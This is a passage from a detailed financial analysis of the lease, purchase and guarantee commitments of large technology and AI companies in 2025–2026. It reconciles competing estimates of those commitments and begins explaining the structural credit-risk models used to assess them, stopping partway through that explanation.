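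| Recognised debt | Amount | Increase from $1.1 trillion of leases | Increase from $2.6 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leung, five companies | $430 billion | 256% | 605% |
| Moody's Ratings, five companies, early 2026 | About $590 billion | 186% | 441% |
| 9fin, larger group | About $800 billion | 138% | 325% |
| Nikkei, five companies | About $1.35 trillion | 81% | 193% |

Nikkei's broad definition best supports a literal reading of Acredia's release. If $2.6 trillion is 150 percent of recognised debt, that debt would be about $1.7 trillion. Nikkei's five companies account for $1.35 trillion, and Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX could perhaps account for the rest. Nikkei also puts Meta's off-balance-sheet obligations, including purchases, at nearly three times its recorded debt. Adding them would nearly quadruple Meta's total, much as Allianz reports.

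But so much debt is hard to reconcile with the study's own leverage figures, which range from 0.2 to 6.8 percent of asset value. At the midpoint of 3.5 percent, $1.7 trillion of debt would require assets worth about $49 trillion, far more than the eight companies are worth. $0.8 trillion would require about $23 trillion, which is much more realistic. The midpoint is only a rough estimate of the true average, but the gap is wide enough to make the narrower definition, and therefore the leases-only reading, more likely.

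The 150 percent figure also seems to be based on undiscounted rents. A 25 percent discount would shrink the $1.1 trillion of leases to about $825 billion, which would add only about 100 percent to debt of $0.8 trillion. If Allianz used the full rents, it overstated how much these leases will add to recognised debt.

Leaving out the purchase commitments, many of which may never become lasting debt, has the opposite effect. The fall of "one to two notches" in credit quality would then reflect about $1.2 trillion of obligations, less than half the headline amount. Putting the full $2.6 trillion into the same models would produce a larger fall.

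## What the eight companies have borrowed and signed, by their own filings

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta account for more than half of the increase that Allianz reports. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, commitments under leases that had not yet started grew by $236 billion at Microsoft, $226 billion at Meta and $61 billion at Alphabet. Alphabet also added about $635 billion of purchase commitments in the first half of 2026. These increases add up to about $1.16 trillion of the total of about $2 trillion. Alphabet and Meta then took on much more in new commitments over the summer.

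The table gives amounts in billions of dollars at the end of June 2025, June 2026 and September 2026, except Oracle's figure, which is for the end of May 2026. A dash marks a missing figure.

| | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alphabet:** long-term debt | about 22 | 98.2 | about 127 |
| Leases not yet commenced | 23.9 | 85.2 | 130.5 |
| Purchase commitments | – | 707.0 | 924.4 |
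| **Meta:** long-term debt | – | – | 80.9 |
| Leases not yet commenced | 52.6 | 279.0 | 355.7 |
| Purchase commitments | – | 349.3 | 454.5 |
| **Microsoft:** long-term debt | – | – | – |
| Leases not yet commenced | 92.7 | 329.1 | – |
| Purchase commitments | – | – | – |
| **Oracle:** long-term debt | – | – | – |
| Leases and purchase commitments together | – | 273.3 | – |
| **Amazon, Apple, Nvidia, SpaceX:** all three items | – | – | – |

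Two of Alphabet's debt figures are estimates. The first subtracts a $25 billion bond sale in November 2025 from its year-end debt, and the second adds the bonds it sold between July and September 2026 to its mid-year debt. The purchase commitments are not quite comparable, because Meta includes short-term orders while Alphabet's $707 billion excludes contracts with a year or less to run. With short-term orders, Alphabet's mid-2026 figure is $811 billion.

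Subtraction gives a rough idea of some missing figures. Axios reported that Morgan Stanley put the five cloud companies' leases at $1.1 trillion, which leaves about $400 billion for Oracle and Amazon after subtracting the other three companies' leases. Hudson Labs puts Oracle's leases at $260 billion, so Amazon's were probably around $150 billion. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) reports that the five companies' leases had reached about $1.3 trillion by November, of which Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle must have had about $820 billion combined.

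### What Alphabet is buying

Alphabet's purchase commitments rose from $72.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $707 billion six months later. Most of the increase probably came in the second quarter, because replacing Alphabet's March figures with its June ones raised Nikkei's count for the five companies by almost $500 billion.

The "significant majority" of the $707 billion is for long-term supply agreements, according to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report for June. Through these agreements, Alphabet reserves factories' future output of components for data centers and products it sells. For example, Alphabet might promise to buy $10 billion worth of chips a year from a memory maker until 2030. The memory maker could then afford to build a new production line, and Alphabet would get its chips even in a shortage. The rest is for electricity and content, such as video rights.

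Alphabet does not name the suppliers. Axios mentions Micron as the kind of memory maker that benefits from such orders, but that doesn't mean Micron has a contract with Alphabet.

Some of the components will end up in other companies' data centers. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet began to record revenue from selling complete systems built around its AI chips, called TPUs. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, on the trade site PPC Land). If customers pay for these systems on delivery, ordering components for them strains Alphabet's finances much less than ordering components for its own use.

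Alphabet expects to complete most of the supply agreements by 2030. $707 billion over four and a half years is about $157 billion a year, close to the $160 billion Alphabet spent on property and equipment in the 12 months to September 2026. Most of the commitments are therefore probably capital spending that Alphabet would have planned anyway but has committed to years in advance.

The supply agreements may also oblige Alphabet to spend more than it does now. Only about 60 percent of its existing technical infrastructure, by cost, is servers and network equipment, and the rest is land and buildings. If its current spending divides the same way, it buys less than $100 billion of equipment a year. The agreements would then require it to buy equipment considerably faster, except to the extent that it resells what it buys.

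The starting figure of $72.5 billion is less certain than the later one. Alphabet's *Commitments and Contingencies* note for the end of 2025 lists only $7.7 billion of long-term purchases, all of them content licences. The $72.5 billion must come from a broader count, possibly one that includes short-term orders. If so, it should be compared with $811 billion, and the increase was even larger than in the usual comparison.

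The commitments had reached $924.4 billion by the end of September, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). The article also gives a wider total of $1.08 trillion, so the $924.4 billion probably corresponds to June's $707 billion and the $1.08 trillion to June's $811 billion.

Alphabet has also promised to cover other companies' payments for data centers and power equipment if those companies default. The most it could have to pay under these guarantees, which it calls backstops, rose from $22.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $51.4 billion in June 2026 and $98.5 billion in September. In June, $43.8 billion of the guarantees counted as derivatives. Alphabet recorded a liability of $0.8 billion for these because it considers default unlikely. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet may take over the lease and use the data center itself or sublet it.

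### The leases of Microsoft, Meta and Oracle

At the end of June 2025, Microsoft had $92.7 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers (Microsoft, 2025). A year later it had $329.1 billion. More than half of the increase came in the last three months, when the total rose from $196.6 billion, according to 中财网's *微软AI数据中心新租赁激增 单季超1300亿美元* ("Microsoft's new AI data center leases surge", 2026). Microsoft had stopped signing new leases for much of 2025 and was still short of data center space. Its head of investor relations attributed the new leases to strong demand. The new leases may also partly make up for the pause. If so, the last quarter's pace is a poor guide to future quarters.

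The leases last from one to 20 years. If they average 15, the $329.1 billion comes to about $22 billion a year once every building is open. Microsoft (2026) reported operating income of $40.6 billion for the three months to June, so less than two months of that income would cover a year's rent.

Meta's leases cost about as much, but Meta is a smaller business. Its leases not yet commenced rose from $52.6 billion in June 2025 to $58.1 billion in September, according to the data site opencapital.sh. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) note gives $182.9 billion at the end of March 2026, more than triple the September figure. The total then grew by an average of about $86 billion a quarter, to $355.7 billion in September 2026. Spread over 15 years, that is about $24 billion a year. Meta's quarterly operating income fell from $20.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $13.0 billion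 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Meta (2026).

In July Meta signed about $68 billion of leases that start in 2027 and 2028, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*. These leases account for most of the net rise between June and September. If Allianz's total uses Meta's figures for 30 June, it leaves them out, even though Meta signed them weeks before the Allianz study appeared.

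At the end of September, Meta also had $454.5 billion of other contracts that it could not cancel. According to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* ("Meta's future spending commitments rise to about $825 billion", 2026), the contracts cover cloud computing, electricity for data centers, and the manufacture of headsets and smart glasses. When the total was $349.3 billion in June, most of it was for infrastructure and capacity in other companies' clouds, according to btw.media. If Meta rents capacity from another company in the panel, a combined total counts part of that cost twice, as it does with suppliers' orders.

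Oracle's obligations were $273.3 billion at the end of May 2026, more than 30 times the amount four years earlier, according to *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*. Almost all of its leases are for data centers, including some for Stargate, a project with OpenAI. Oracle expects the last of its leases to start in the fiscal year ending in May 2029, while some of Meta's will start as late as 2036. A much larger share of Oracle's obligations than of Meta's will therefore become recognised debt within three years.

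### The bond sales behind the 86 percent

The cloud companies used to borrow little and pay for data centers with cash from their businesses. *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together sold $20 billion of bonds in 2024 and $109 billion in 2025, about $90 billion of it in the last four months of that year. They sold another $152 billion in the first four and a half months of 2026.

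| Date | Company | Amount | Maturities |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Oracle | $18 billion | – |
| October 2025 | Meta | $30 billion | Up to 40 years |
| November 2025 | Alphabet | $25 billion | Up to 50 years |
| February 2026 | Oracle | $30 billion | – |
| January to March 2026 | Alphabet | $20 billion | 15 years on average |
| | | £5.5 billion | 31 years on average |
| | | 3.1 billion Swiss francs | 10 years on average |
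| April to June 2026 | Alphabet | €9 billion | 13 years on average |
| | | 8.5 billion Canadian dollars | 15 years on average |
| | | ¥576.5 billion | 8 years on average |

Amazon also made what the trade press called the largest corporate bond sale ever. Eufinger and Sakasai list no Microsoft bond among the main sales.

These sales are large enough to explain the 86 percent increase in debt. The five companies sold at least $242 billion of bonds between September 2025 and mid-May 2026. If the eight companies' debt grew by that amount, and this was an 86 percent increase, it rose from about $280 billion to about $520 billion. Leung's count of $430 billion for the five cloud companies would leave about $90 billion for Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX, which is plausible because Apple has borrowed for years to buy back its own shares. The check is rough because it ignores repayments and any bonds sold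 in the summer of 2025 or between mid-May and the end of June 2026.

The companies also vary widely around the average. Alphabet's long-term debt more than quadrupled in the year to June 2026. It sold so many bonds that it borrowed in six currencies, including through a sterling bond due in 2126. Investors were eager to lend, at least at first. Meta's bond sale in October 2025 attracted $125 billion of orders, more than four times the amount on offer.

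Interest and bond repayments put little pressure on Alphabet, whose obligations outside its balance sheet require far more cash. In the second quarter of 2026 its interest, including interest it added to the cost of unfinished buildings, came to $1.6 billion, or 4 percent of its operating income. Within a year it had to repay only $2 billion of bonds, but it had to pay $200.7 billion under its purchase contracts and other commitments.

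### Why Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX are different

The five cloud companies build and rent data centers to run AI for themselves and for customers. Apple mainly sells phones and other devices and has spent far less on data centers. Nikkei, Moody's, Morgan Stanley and 9fin leave it out of their counts, which suggests they consider its AI contracts small. Including Apple probably lowers the panel's average increase in debt, because Apple started with a lot of debt and has had less reason to add to it.

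Nvidia designs the chips that the cloud companies order, but other companies manufacture them, so its obligations are largely orders for components and manufacturing capacity. Only a loose estimate of their size is possible. Morgan Stanley counted $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments at seven companies, including Nvidia and the chip maker Broadcom, while Moody's counted $1.57 trillion at the five cloud companies. If both counted the same way, Nvidia and Broadcom together had about $130 billion of these commitments.

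Nvidia normally pays for these orders by selling finished chips. It would have trouble if customers stopped buying after it had committed to buying the components. It has no 15-year leases like those Meta and Microsoft have signed, so its commitments should shrink fairly quickly once it stops placing new orders.

SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, became an AI company in February 2026 when it took over xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot and runs large data centers in Memphis. Elon Musk controlled both companies. SpaceX sold shares to the public in early June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX was the only company in 9fin's group with larger obligations on its balance sheet than off it. One reason may be that xAI built its own data centers instead of waiting for landlords to deliver them.

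SpaceX also makes the 86 percent increase harder to interpret. It was private in mid-2025 and published no quarterly reports, so any figure for that date has to come from documents it released later. If Allianz compared SpaceX's debt before and after its merger with xAI, some of the increase is debt that xAI already had.

### The money available to pay

The table compares the resources of the three companies with the most complete figures.

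| | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow, one quarter of 2026 | $42.3 billion (July to September) | $32.2 billion (January to March) | – |
| Capital spending, one quarter of 2026 | $51.4 billion (July to September) | $19.8 billion (January to March) | $45.2 billion (July to September) |
| Cash and securities | $242.5 billion (June 2026) | $81.2 billion (March 2026) | $78.3 billion (March 2026) |
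| Contracted customer revenue | $567.7 billion (September 2026) | – | $375 billion (June 2025) |

Operating cash flow is the money a business brings in after paying its running costs but before paying for buildings and equipment. In June 2026 Eufinger and Sakasai wrote that only Microsoft would have much of it left that year after capital spending. They expected Alphabet and Meta to have a little left. Oracle's capital spending was on course to be about twice its operating cash flow, and Amazon's would also exceed its operating cash flow.

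Alphabet has since used up that margin. Its capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow in the second and third quarters, and by $4.8 billion over the first nine months of 2026. Part of the third-quarter gap came from temporary effects, such as inventory growth and a $5.2 billion payment for a European antitrust fine. But Alphabet plans to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter, according to Rijo, so the gap will probably widen.

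Meta is probably in a similar position. In July, Meta (2026) planned to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. Meta (2026) had reported spending $19.8 billion in the first quarter, which left an average of $37 billion to $42 billion per quarter for the rest of the year. Its operating cash flow in the first quarter was only $32.2 billion. Meta also agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly all US states and lost a $25 billion case in New Mexico. It plans to sell a new class of non-voting shares to raise cash, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

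Alphabet has raised large sums by both borrowing and selling shares. In June 2026 it raised about $50 billion by selling common and preferred shares, including $10 billion of common shares to Berkshire Hathaway. In the third quarter it sold another $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of bonds. Share sales are better for bondholders than new debt because they add to the equity that protects them.

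A good part of Alphabet's $242.5 billion of cash and securities is probably shares in SpaceX. Its marketable securities, which include shares as well as bonds, grew by $90 billion in the first half of 2026, although it bought only about $10 billion more than it sold. Google owned roughly 6 percent of SpaceX at the end of 2025, according to Fortune, and that stake became tradable when SpaceX went public. Because SpaceX is an AI company, its shares would probably lose value in the same slump that made Alphabet need the money. Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings in the third quarter.

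Microsoft has a smaller reserve, with $78.3 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of March, down from $94.6 billion nine months earlier (Microsoft, 2026). It spent $45.2 billion on capital projects in its latest quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

Cloud companies also have commitments from their own customers. If a bank signs a five-year cloud contract for $1 billion and has used $200 million of services, the remaining $800 million is contracted revenue, often called backlog. Google Cloud's backlog nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 to more than $460 billion, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Alphabet (2026) put it at $514 billion in June. This backlog helps explain the rush of supply agreements, since Alphabet needs the computers before it can deliver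 the services.

Alphabet's total backlog of $567.7 billion in September was a little more than half of its $1.05 trillion of leases and purchase commitments. According to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* page, the backlog excludes contracts that customers can cancel and those that originally ran for a year or less, so the figure is fairly firm. Alphabet also earns most of its revenue from advertising, which never enters the backlog. But backlog is revenue, and Alphabet must also use it to pay for staff, electricity and other costs.

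Some of the customers also depend on Alphabet's money. The backlog includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. Anthropic has committed to buying at least five gigawatts of computing capacity, and Alphabet has invested $13.3 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $30 billion more, according to Fortune. Microsoft and Oracle similarly depend on OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) expected to receive about $150 billion, or 40 percent of its $375 billion in contracted revenue, within a year. Meta has no large backlog to set against its contracts because advertisers mostly buy its ads as they go.

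### When the payments fall due, and which contracts can be cancelled

The purchase commitments fall due much earlier than the leases. At the end of June 2026, Alphabet had $811 billion of purchase commitments and had to pay about a quarter of that within a year, more than the roughly $180 billion of operating cash flow it generated in the 12 months to September. It expects to pay most of the rest by 2030, although its energy contracts run as late as 2054.

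Meta's largest payments are getting closer. In September it had $121.4 billion due in 2027, up from $81.7 billion three months earlier, according to 金融界. At the first quarter's pace, its operating cash flow would be about $129 billion a year. The contracts won't necessarily consume almost all of that cash, because operating cash flow is what remains after running costs such as cloud services. But Meta has already committed to this much of next year's spending, so it can't quickly cut it if advertising revenue falls.

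Rents are spread over much longer periods.

| | Leases begin | Length of leases |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (June 2026) | 2026 to 2031 | 1 to 26 years |
| Meta (June 2026) | 2026 to 2036 | More than 1 year, up to 30 |
| Microsoft (June 2026) | Mid-2026 to mid-2033 | 1 to 20 years |
| Oracle (autumn 2026) | Autumn 2026 to mid-2029 | – |

Under a 30-year lease that begins in 2036, Meta would pay rent until 2066. A company in trouble in 2028 would owe only a small part of its total lease commitments that year, but it would still owe rent for decades afterward.

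Few of these contracts are easy to exit. Meta describes its $454.5 billion in commitments as non-cancelable. It has a separate commitment of up to $14.7 billion for cloud services over five years, which may shrink if the provider resells the capacity. Some of Microsoft's leases depend on conditions not yet met, as btw.media points out, so the full $329.1 billion may never fall due. Alphabet can end some of its guarantees early by making a payment. Its reported total includes only the minimum quantities in contracts with variable terms and leaves out power contracts with no minimum, so its actual purchases could be higher.

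Delays in handing over a building can postpone the tenant's rent, but chips ordered under a separate contract may still arrive on time, leaving the tenant to pay for equipment it can't yet use. Sean identifies construction and power connections as the main causes of delay. Microsoft has already had to wait for some of the capacity it expected from other companies, according to EconoTimes.

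## Other estimates from the same filings, and why they differ

In 2026, at least eight other organizations added up the technology companies' off-balance-sheet obligations. Their totals range from $662 billion in February to more than $4 trillion in November. They differ mostly because the organizations used filings from different dates and counted different companies and contracts.

The newspaper Nikkei counted $1.65 trillion in July, according to The Next Web's *Five tech giants are hiding $1.65tn in AI debt*. KBRA (2026), a US rating agency, found about $3.2 trillion in August. In November, the Federal Reserve found more than $3 trillion, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Also in November, the European Central Bank put its figure at more than $4 trillion in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), quoted by Lichtenberg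 (2026) in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*.

In the table, "five" means Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Some of the filing dates are inferred from the publication dates.

| Published in 2026 | Count by | Filings up to | Companies | Included | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Moody's | December 2025 | Five | Leases not yet commenced | $662 billion |
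| July | Nikkei | About March 2026 | Five | Leases, purchase and construction commitments | $1.65 trillion |
| August | Morgan Stanley | About June 2026 | Five for leases; also Nvidia and Broadcom for purchases | Leases, purchase commitments | $2.8 trillion |
| August | KBRA | About June 2026 | Five, Nvidia, Broadcom | Leases, purchases, construction, cloud capacity, guarantees | About $3.2 trillion |
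| August | 9fin | About June 2026 | Five, Nvidia, SpaceX | Leases, unconditional purchase commitments | $2.7 trillion |
| September | Allianz | About June 2026 | Five or eight | Leases, long-term contracts | About $2.6 trillion |
| September | Moody's | About June 2026 | Five | Leases, purchases, guarantees | $2.8 trillion |
| November | Federal Reserve | June 2026 | Five, Nvidia, Broadcom | Leases, take-or-pay contracts, residual value guarantees | Over $3 trillion |
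| November | ECB | June 2026 | Five, Nvidia, Broadcom, Anthropic | "Total off-balance-sheet commitments" | Over $4 trillion |
| November | Cape Fear Advisors | About June 2026 | Five, Nvidia, Broadcom | Leases, purchases, guarantees | $3.18 trillion |

Morgan Stanley's total is the sum of $1.1 trillion of leases and $1.7 trillion of purchases, which Axios rounded up to "roughly" $3 trillion.

### One quarter made a difference of $1 trillion

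Nikkei's July count and Moody's September count cover the same five companies. If guarantees are left out of Moody's count, the two also cover much the same contracts. Moody's total is then about $2.66 trillion, still $1 trillion higher than Nikkei's, mainly because Moody's could use filings that came out one quarter later.

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft account for most of the gap. Alphabet's new filing added about $490 billion. Meta's leases and purchase commitments came to $628 billion by the end of June, $208 billion more than Nikkei's figure of about $420 billion for its obligations. Microsoft's leases grew by $133 billion in the same three months. That leaves about $180 billion for Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft's purchase commitments and any differences in method.

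An estimate's publication date can therefore be misleading. The two central banks published theirs in November, but their figures run only through June, as do those in Morgan Stanley's August analysis. Alphabet and Meta alone added about $445 billion of leases and purchase commitments between June and September. If the other three companies' obligations didn't shrink, the five had at least $3.1 trillion by the end of September, not counting guarantees.

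### Chip makers and AI developers

Totals that include Nvidia depend heavily on which Nvidia report they use. In July, The Next Web put Nvidia's purchase obligations at $119 billion, which must come from Nvidia's report for the quarter that ended in April. Cape Fear Advisors, which used each company's filing closest to 30 June, found $279 billion of supply and capacity contracts at Nvidia. Nvidia's quarters end about a month after most of the other companies' quarters, so this figure probably dates from late July.

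The rough estimate of $130 billion in commitments for Nvidia and Broadcom together fits Nvidia's April figure, but by late July Nvidia alone had more than twice as much.

The ECB's total is at least $800 billion higher than Cape Fear Advisors', and the only company it adds is Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Anthropic rents a very large amount of computing capacity, so its contracts probably account for much of the gap. But Lichtenberg notes that the ECB and the Federal Reserve also used different methods, so the whole gap can't be attributed to Anthropic.

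Including an AI developer in the total also adds to the double counting that suppliers' orders cause. If Anthropic agrees to buy $20 billion of computing capacity from Alphabet, and Alphabet signs $15 billion of leases and chip orders to provide it, a total that covers both companies rises by $35 billion.

Counts that leave out AI developers miss the rent those companies have agreed to pay. For example, OpenAI is to rent a large campus in Ohio from the developer SB Energy, but that rent isn't included in a count of the five cloud companies or of the seven companies the Federal Reserve used.

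### Orders, guarantees and maximum amounts

Even for one company, the choice of which contracts to count can change the total by $100 billion, as with Alphabet's short-term orders. Moody's faced a similar choice with leases in February. The five companies owed $969 billion in future rent, but $307 billion of that was on leases that had started, for which they had already recorded liabilities.

Guarantees are harder to add up because the company may never have to pay them. Meta's Louisiana campus, for example, has initial leases of about $12.3 billion and a $28 billion residual value guarantee. Counting the guarantee at its maximum raises the total for the campus from about $12.3 billion to about $40.3 billion.

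Meta would owe both amounts in full only if it left after the first term and the campus was then worth nothing, so $40.3 billion is a poor forecast of what it will pay.

Excluding guarantees would change most counts only slightly. Cape Fear Advisors found $115 billion in guarantees at the seven companies, about 4 percent of the total. Alphabet had given about 45 percent of them. Meta and Broadcom had each given just under $30 billion, and Oracle and Nvidia less than $4 billion each.

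On 17 August Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion at the Ohio campus, which it must pay if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make up missed payments. The guarantee takes effect as the leases start and shrinks over 20 years. It raises the earlier $115 billion in guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7 percent of the total. The Federal Reserve probably left it out, because its chart stops in June.

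Moody's figures for guarantees can be only partly explained. Its figure of $51 billion for the end of 2025 is almost exactly the sum of Alphabet's $22.6 billion and Meta's $28 billion. By September, Moody's figure for the five companies was $137 billion, but the amounts Cape Fear Advisors found for them total only $83 billion. Moody's may have included guarantees that the companies signed after June, or used a broader definition.

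KBRA recommends analyzing debt-like obligations, operating commitments and guarantees separately, because what companies eventually pay on each depends on different things. A single total gives a dollar of each the same weight, even though companies will almost certainly pay the rent on signed leases, while Nvidia will pay under its guarantee only if another party fails to pay.

### Discounting

Discounting explains little of the difference between the estimates, because all those whose method is known use undiscounted amounts. The Federal Reserve and Moody's describe their lease figures as undiscounted, and KBRA calls its amounts gross.

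Discounting matters much more when someone compares these totals with debt. Taking 25 percent off the $1.14 trillion of leases that Cape Fear Advisors found would remove about $285 billion. The $1.93 trillion of purchases would shrink less, because companies pay for most orders sooner. If they pay evenly over four and a half years, as Alphabet roughly expects to, discounting at 5 percent would remove about 10 percent, or $200 billion. The two reductions add up to almost half a trillion dollars, or 15 percent of the total.

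### From Moody's February figure to its September one

Moody's headline figure rose from $662 billion to $2.8 trillion in seven months, but the first figure covered only leases, while the second also included purchases and guarantees. According to All-Weather Media, the September report also gave the earlier amounts for purchases and guarantees, so readers can separate growth in the obligations from the effect of adding categories. The report gave the lease total only as more than $1 trillion, but subtracting purchases and guarantees from $2.8 trillion leaves about $1.09 trillion.

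| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet commenced, end of 2025 | – | $662 billion |
| Add purchase commitments at the same date | +$528 billion | $1,190 billion |
| Add guarantees at the same date | +$51 billion | $1,241 billion |
| Growth in leases | +$431 billion | $1,672 billion |
| Growth in purchase commitments | +$1,042 billion | $2,714 billion |
| Growth in guarantees | +$86 billion | $2,800 billion |

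About $580 billion of the difference, or 27 percent, comes from counting more kinds of contract, and the rest is growth. On a consistent basis, the obligations grew by a factor of about 2.3 in half a year, although the headline totals more than quadrupled. Alphabet accounts for roughly $635 billion of the growth in purchases if Moody's used the same starting figure for Alphabet as Morgan Stanley did.

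### From Morgan Stanley's total to Allianz's

Morgan Stanley's estimate of $2.8 trillion is $200 billion higher than Allianz's. If Allianz counted only the five cloud companies, as its Dutch release indicates, most of the gap comes from the two chip makers.

| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley's leases and purchases | – | $2.80 trillion |
| Remove Nvidia's and Broadcom's orders | –$0.13 trillion | $2.67 trillion |
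| Unexplained | –$0.07 trillion | $2.60 trillion |

The unexplained $70 billion could be due to rounding. Morgan Stanley rounded each of its two figures to the nearest $100 billion, so their sum could be off by up to $100 billion.

The gap is harder to explain if Allianz counted all eight companies in its panel. The total would then keep Nvidia's orders, lose Broadcom's, and add Apple's and SpaceX's. It should be about $2.8 trillion, or more than $2.9 trillion with Nvidia's July figures, which came out two weeks before the study. To reach $2.6 trillion, Allianz would have had to leave out $200 billion to $350 billion of contracts that Morgan Stanley or Cape Fear Advisors included. This makes it more likely that Allianz counted only five companies, but doesn't prove it, because 9fin reached only $2.7 trillion with Nvidia and SpaceX included, perhaps because it counted only unconditional purchases.

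The estimate of about $0.8 trillion for recognised debt suggested that Allianz's models used little more than the leases, and two other figures support that estimate. Axios reports that the seven companies had an estimated $770 billion of debt and lease obligations on their balance sheets. Lichtenberg quotes Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, as expecting their debt to exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026.

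### Growth rates over different periods

The counts also give very different impressions of how fast the obligations are growing. A yearly rate makes them easier to compare. If a total rises from $A$ to $B$ in $t$ years, it has multiplied each year by an average of

$$g = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/t}$$

| Count | Period | Increase | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei | Four years to early 2026 | About 8 times | 1.7 times |
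| Moody's | End of 2023 to mid-2026 | $350 billion to $2.8 trillion | 2.3 times |
| KBRA | End of 2024 to mid-2026 | $575 billion to $3.2 trillion | 3.1 times |
| Allianz | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | $573 billion to $2.6 trillion | 4.5 times |
| Moody's | End of 2025 to mid-2026 | $1.24 trillion to $2.8 trillion | 5.1 times |

The periods these estimates cover all end within a few months of each other, and the shorter ones show faster growth, as one would expect if the companies began signing commitments much faster in 2026. Allianz's rate is therefore consistent with the others, but it describes an exceptional year. Another year at that rate would bring the total to almost $12 trillion, which is hard to imagine given what these companies earn.

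A growth rate will also be too high if the starting figure leaves out something that the final one includes. For example, if Allianz's $573 billion omitted $100 billion of a type of order that it counted a year later, the total would really have grown to 3.9 times its starting level, not 4.5. Allianz hasn't published enough detail to rule this out.

Alphabet's long-term purchase commitments show how much such growth rates depend on the starting figure. The commitments grew about 90-fold in six months from the $7.7 billion in the company's year-end note, but only about tenfold from Morgan Stanley's $72.5 billion. The dollar increase is a more reliable measure for obligations that started small, because it changes much less with the starting figure. For Alphabet, it is about $700 billion from the first figure and $635 billion from the second.

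### Why agreement between the counts is weak evidence

Estimates that cover the same companies, contracts and dates are close to each other. Cape Fear Advisors' total is within about 4 percent of the $3.07 trillion it reads off the Federal Reserve's chart. Without Nvidia's orders, Cape Fear's figure for leases and purchases is at most $2.79 trillion, compared with Moody's $2.66 trillion for the five cloud companies. Broadcom's orders must account for part of that difference. Allianz's figure is therefore unlikely to contain a large arithmetical error.

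All of these estimates add up figures from the same notes in the companies' filings, so any problem in the notes affects every total. Some of Microsoft's leases depend on conditions that may never be met. If they aren't, every estimate that includes Microsoft's full $329 billion overstates its obligations. The same estimates understate Alphabet's obligations, because its reported commitments leave out power contracts with no minimum purchase.

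A more independent check would compare the notes in the technology companies' filings with the rent promised to their landlords and the orders held by their chip and memory suppliers. If the amounts roughly matched, the total would be much better supported. This would be difficult because many landlords are private companies and suppliers rarely break down their orders by customer.

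## How the study turns debt into a measure of credit risk

The size of a debt alone is a poor guide to its risk. Owing $100 billion would bankrupt most companies, but it is only about 3 percent of the value of a company worth $3 trillion. Allianz therefore applied three structural credit models to the eight companies' debts and share prices. These models estimate default risk from the value and volatility of a company's assets and the size of its debt. The three are Robert Merton's 1974 model, a "KMV-inspired" version of the model that the firm KMV sold to banks, and CreditGrades, which the risk firm RiskMetrics and three large banks published in 2002.

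### Shares as an option on the company

A call option is the right to buy something at an agreed price on an agreed date. Someone with an option to buy a house for $400,000 in five years will use it if the house is then worth $500,000. If the house is worth $300,000, the holder lets the option lapse and loses only the price paid for the option.

Shareholders of an indebted company hold such an option on its assets, as Merton explained to Mitchell (2004) in *A Model Mind*. When the debt falls due, they can "buy" the assets by repaying it or leave them to the lenders. In *Portfolio Management of Default Risk*, KMV's own account of its method, Kealhofer and Bohn (1993) explain that a lender has in effect made a perfectly safe loan and sold the shareholders a put option, the right to hand over the assets instead of repaying the debt.

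Merton's company has a single debt, due in one payment. The Black-Scholes formula for pricing options then gives the value of its shares:

$$E = V\,N(d_1) - D\,e^{-rT} N(d_2)$$

$$d_1 = \frac{\ln(V/D) + (r + \sigma^2/2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T}$$

Here *E* is the market value of all the shares, *V* is the market value of the assets, *D* is the amount owed, *T* is the number of years until that debt is due, and *r* is the yearly interest rate on safe bonds. The volatility σ measures how much the asset value typically moves in a year, and *N*(*x*) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *x*.

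Lenders own whatever the shareholders don't, so the debt is worth *V* − *E*. The credit spread *s* is the yield that this price implies, less the safe rate:

$$s = -\frac{1}{T}\ln\left(\frac{V-E}{D}\right) - r$$

The distance to default (*DD*) comes from the same quantities, except that the expected yearly growth of the assets, or drift μ, replaces the safe rate:

$$DD = \frac{\ln(V/D) + (\mu - \sigma^2/2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}$$

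It is the number of standard deviations between the company's expected position and default. The probability of default is *N*(−*DD*).

### Working backwards from the share price

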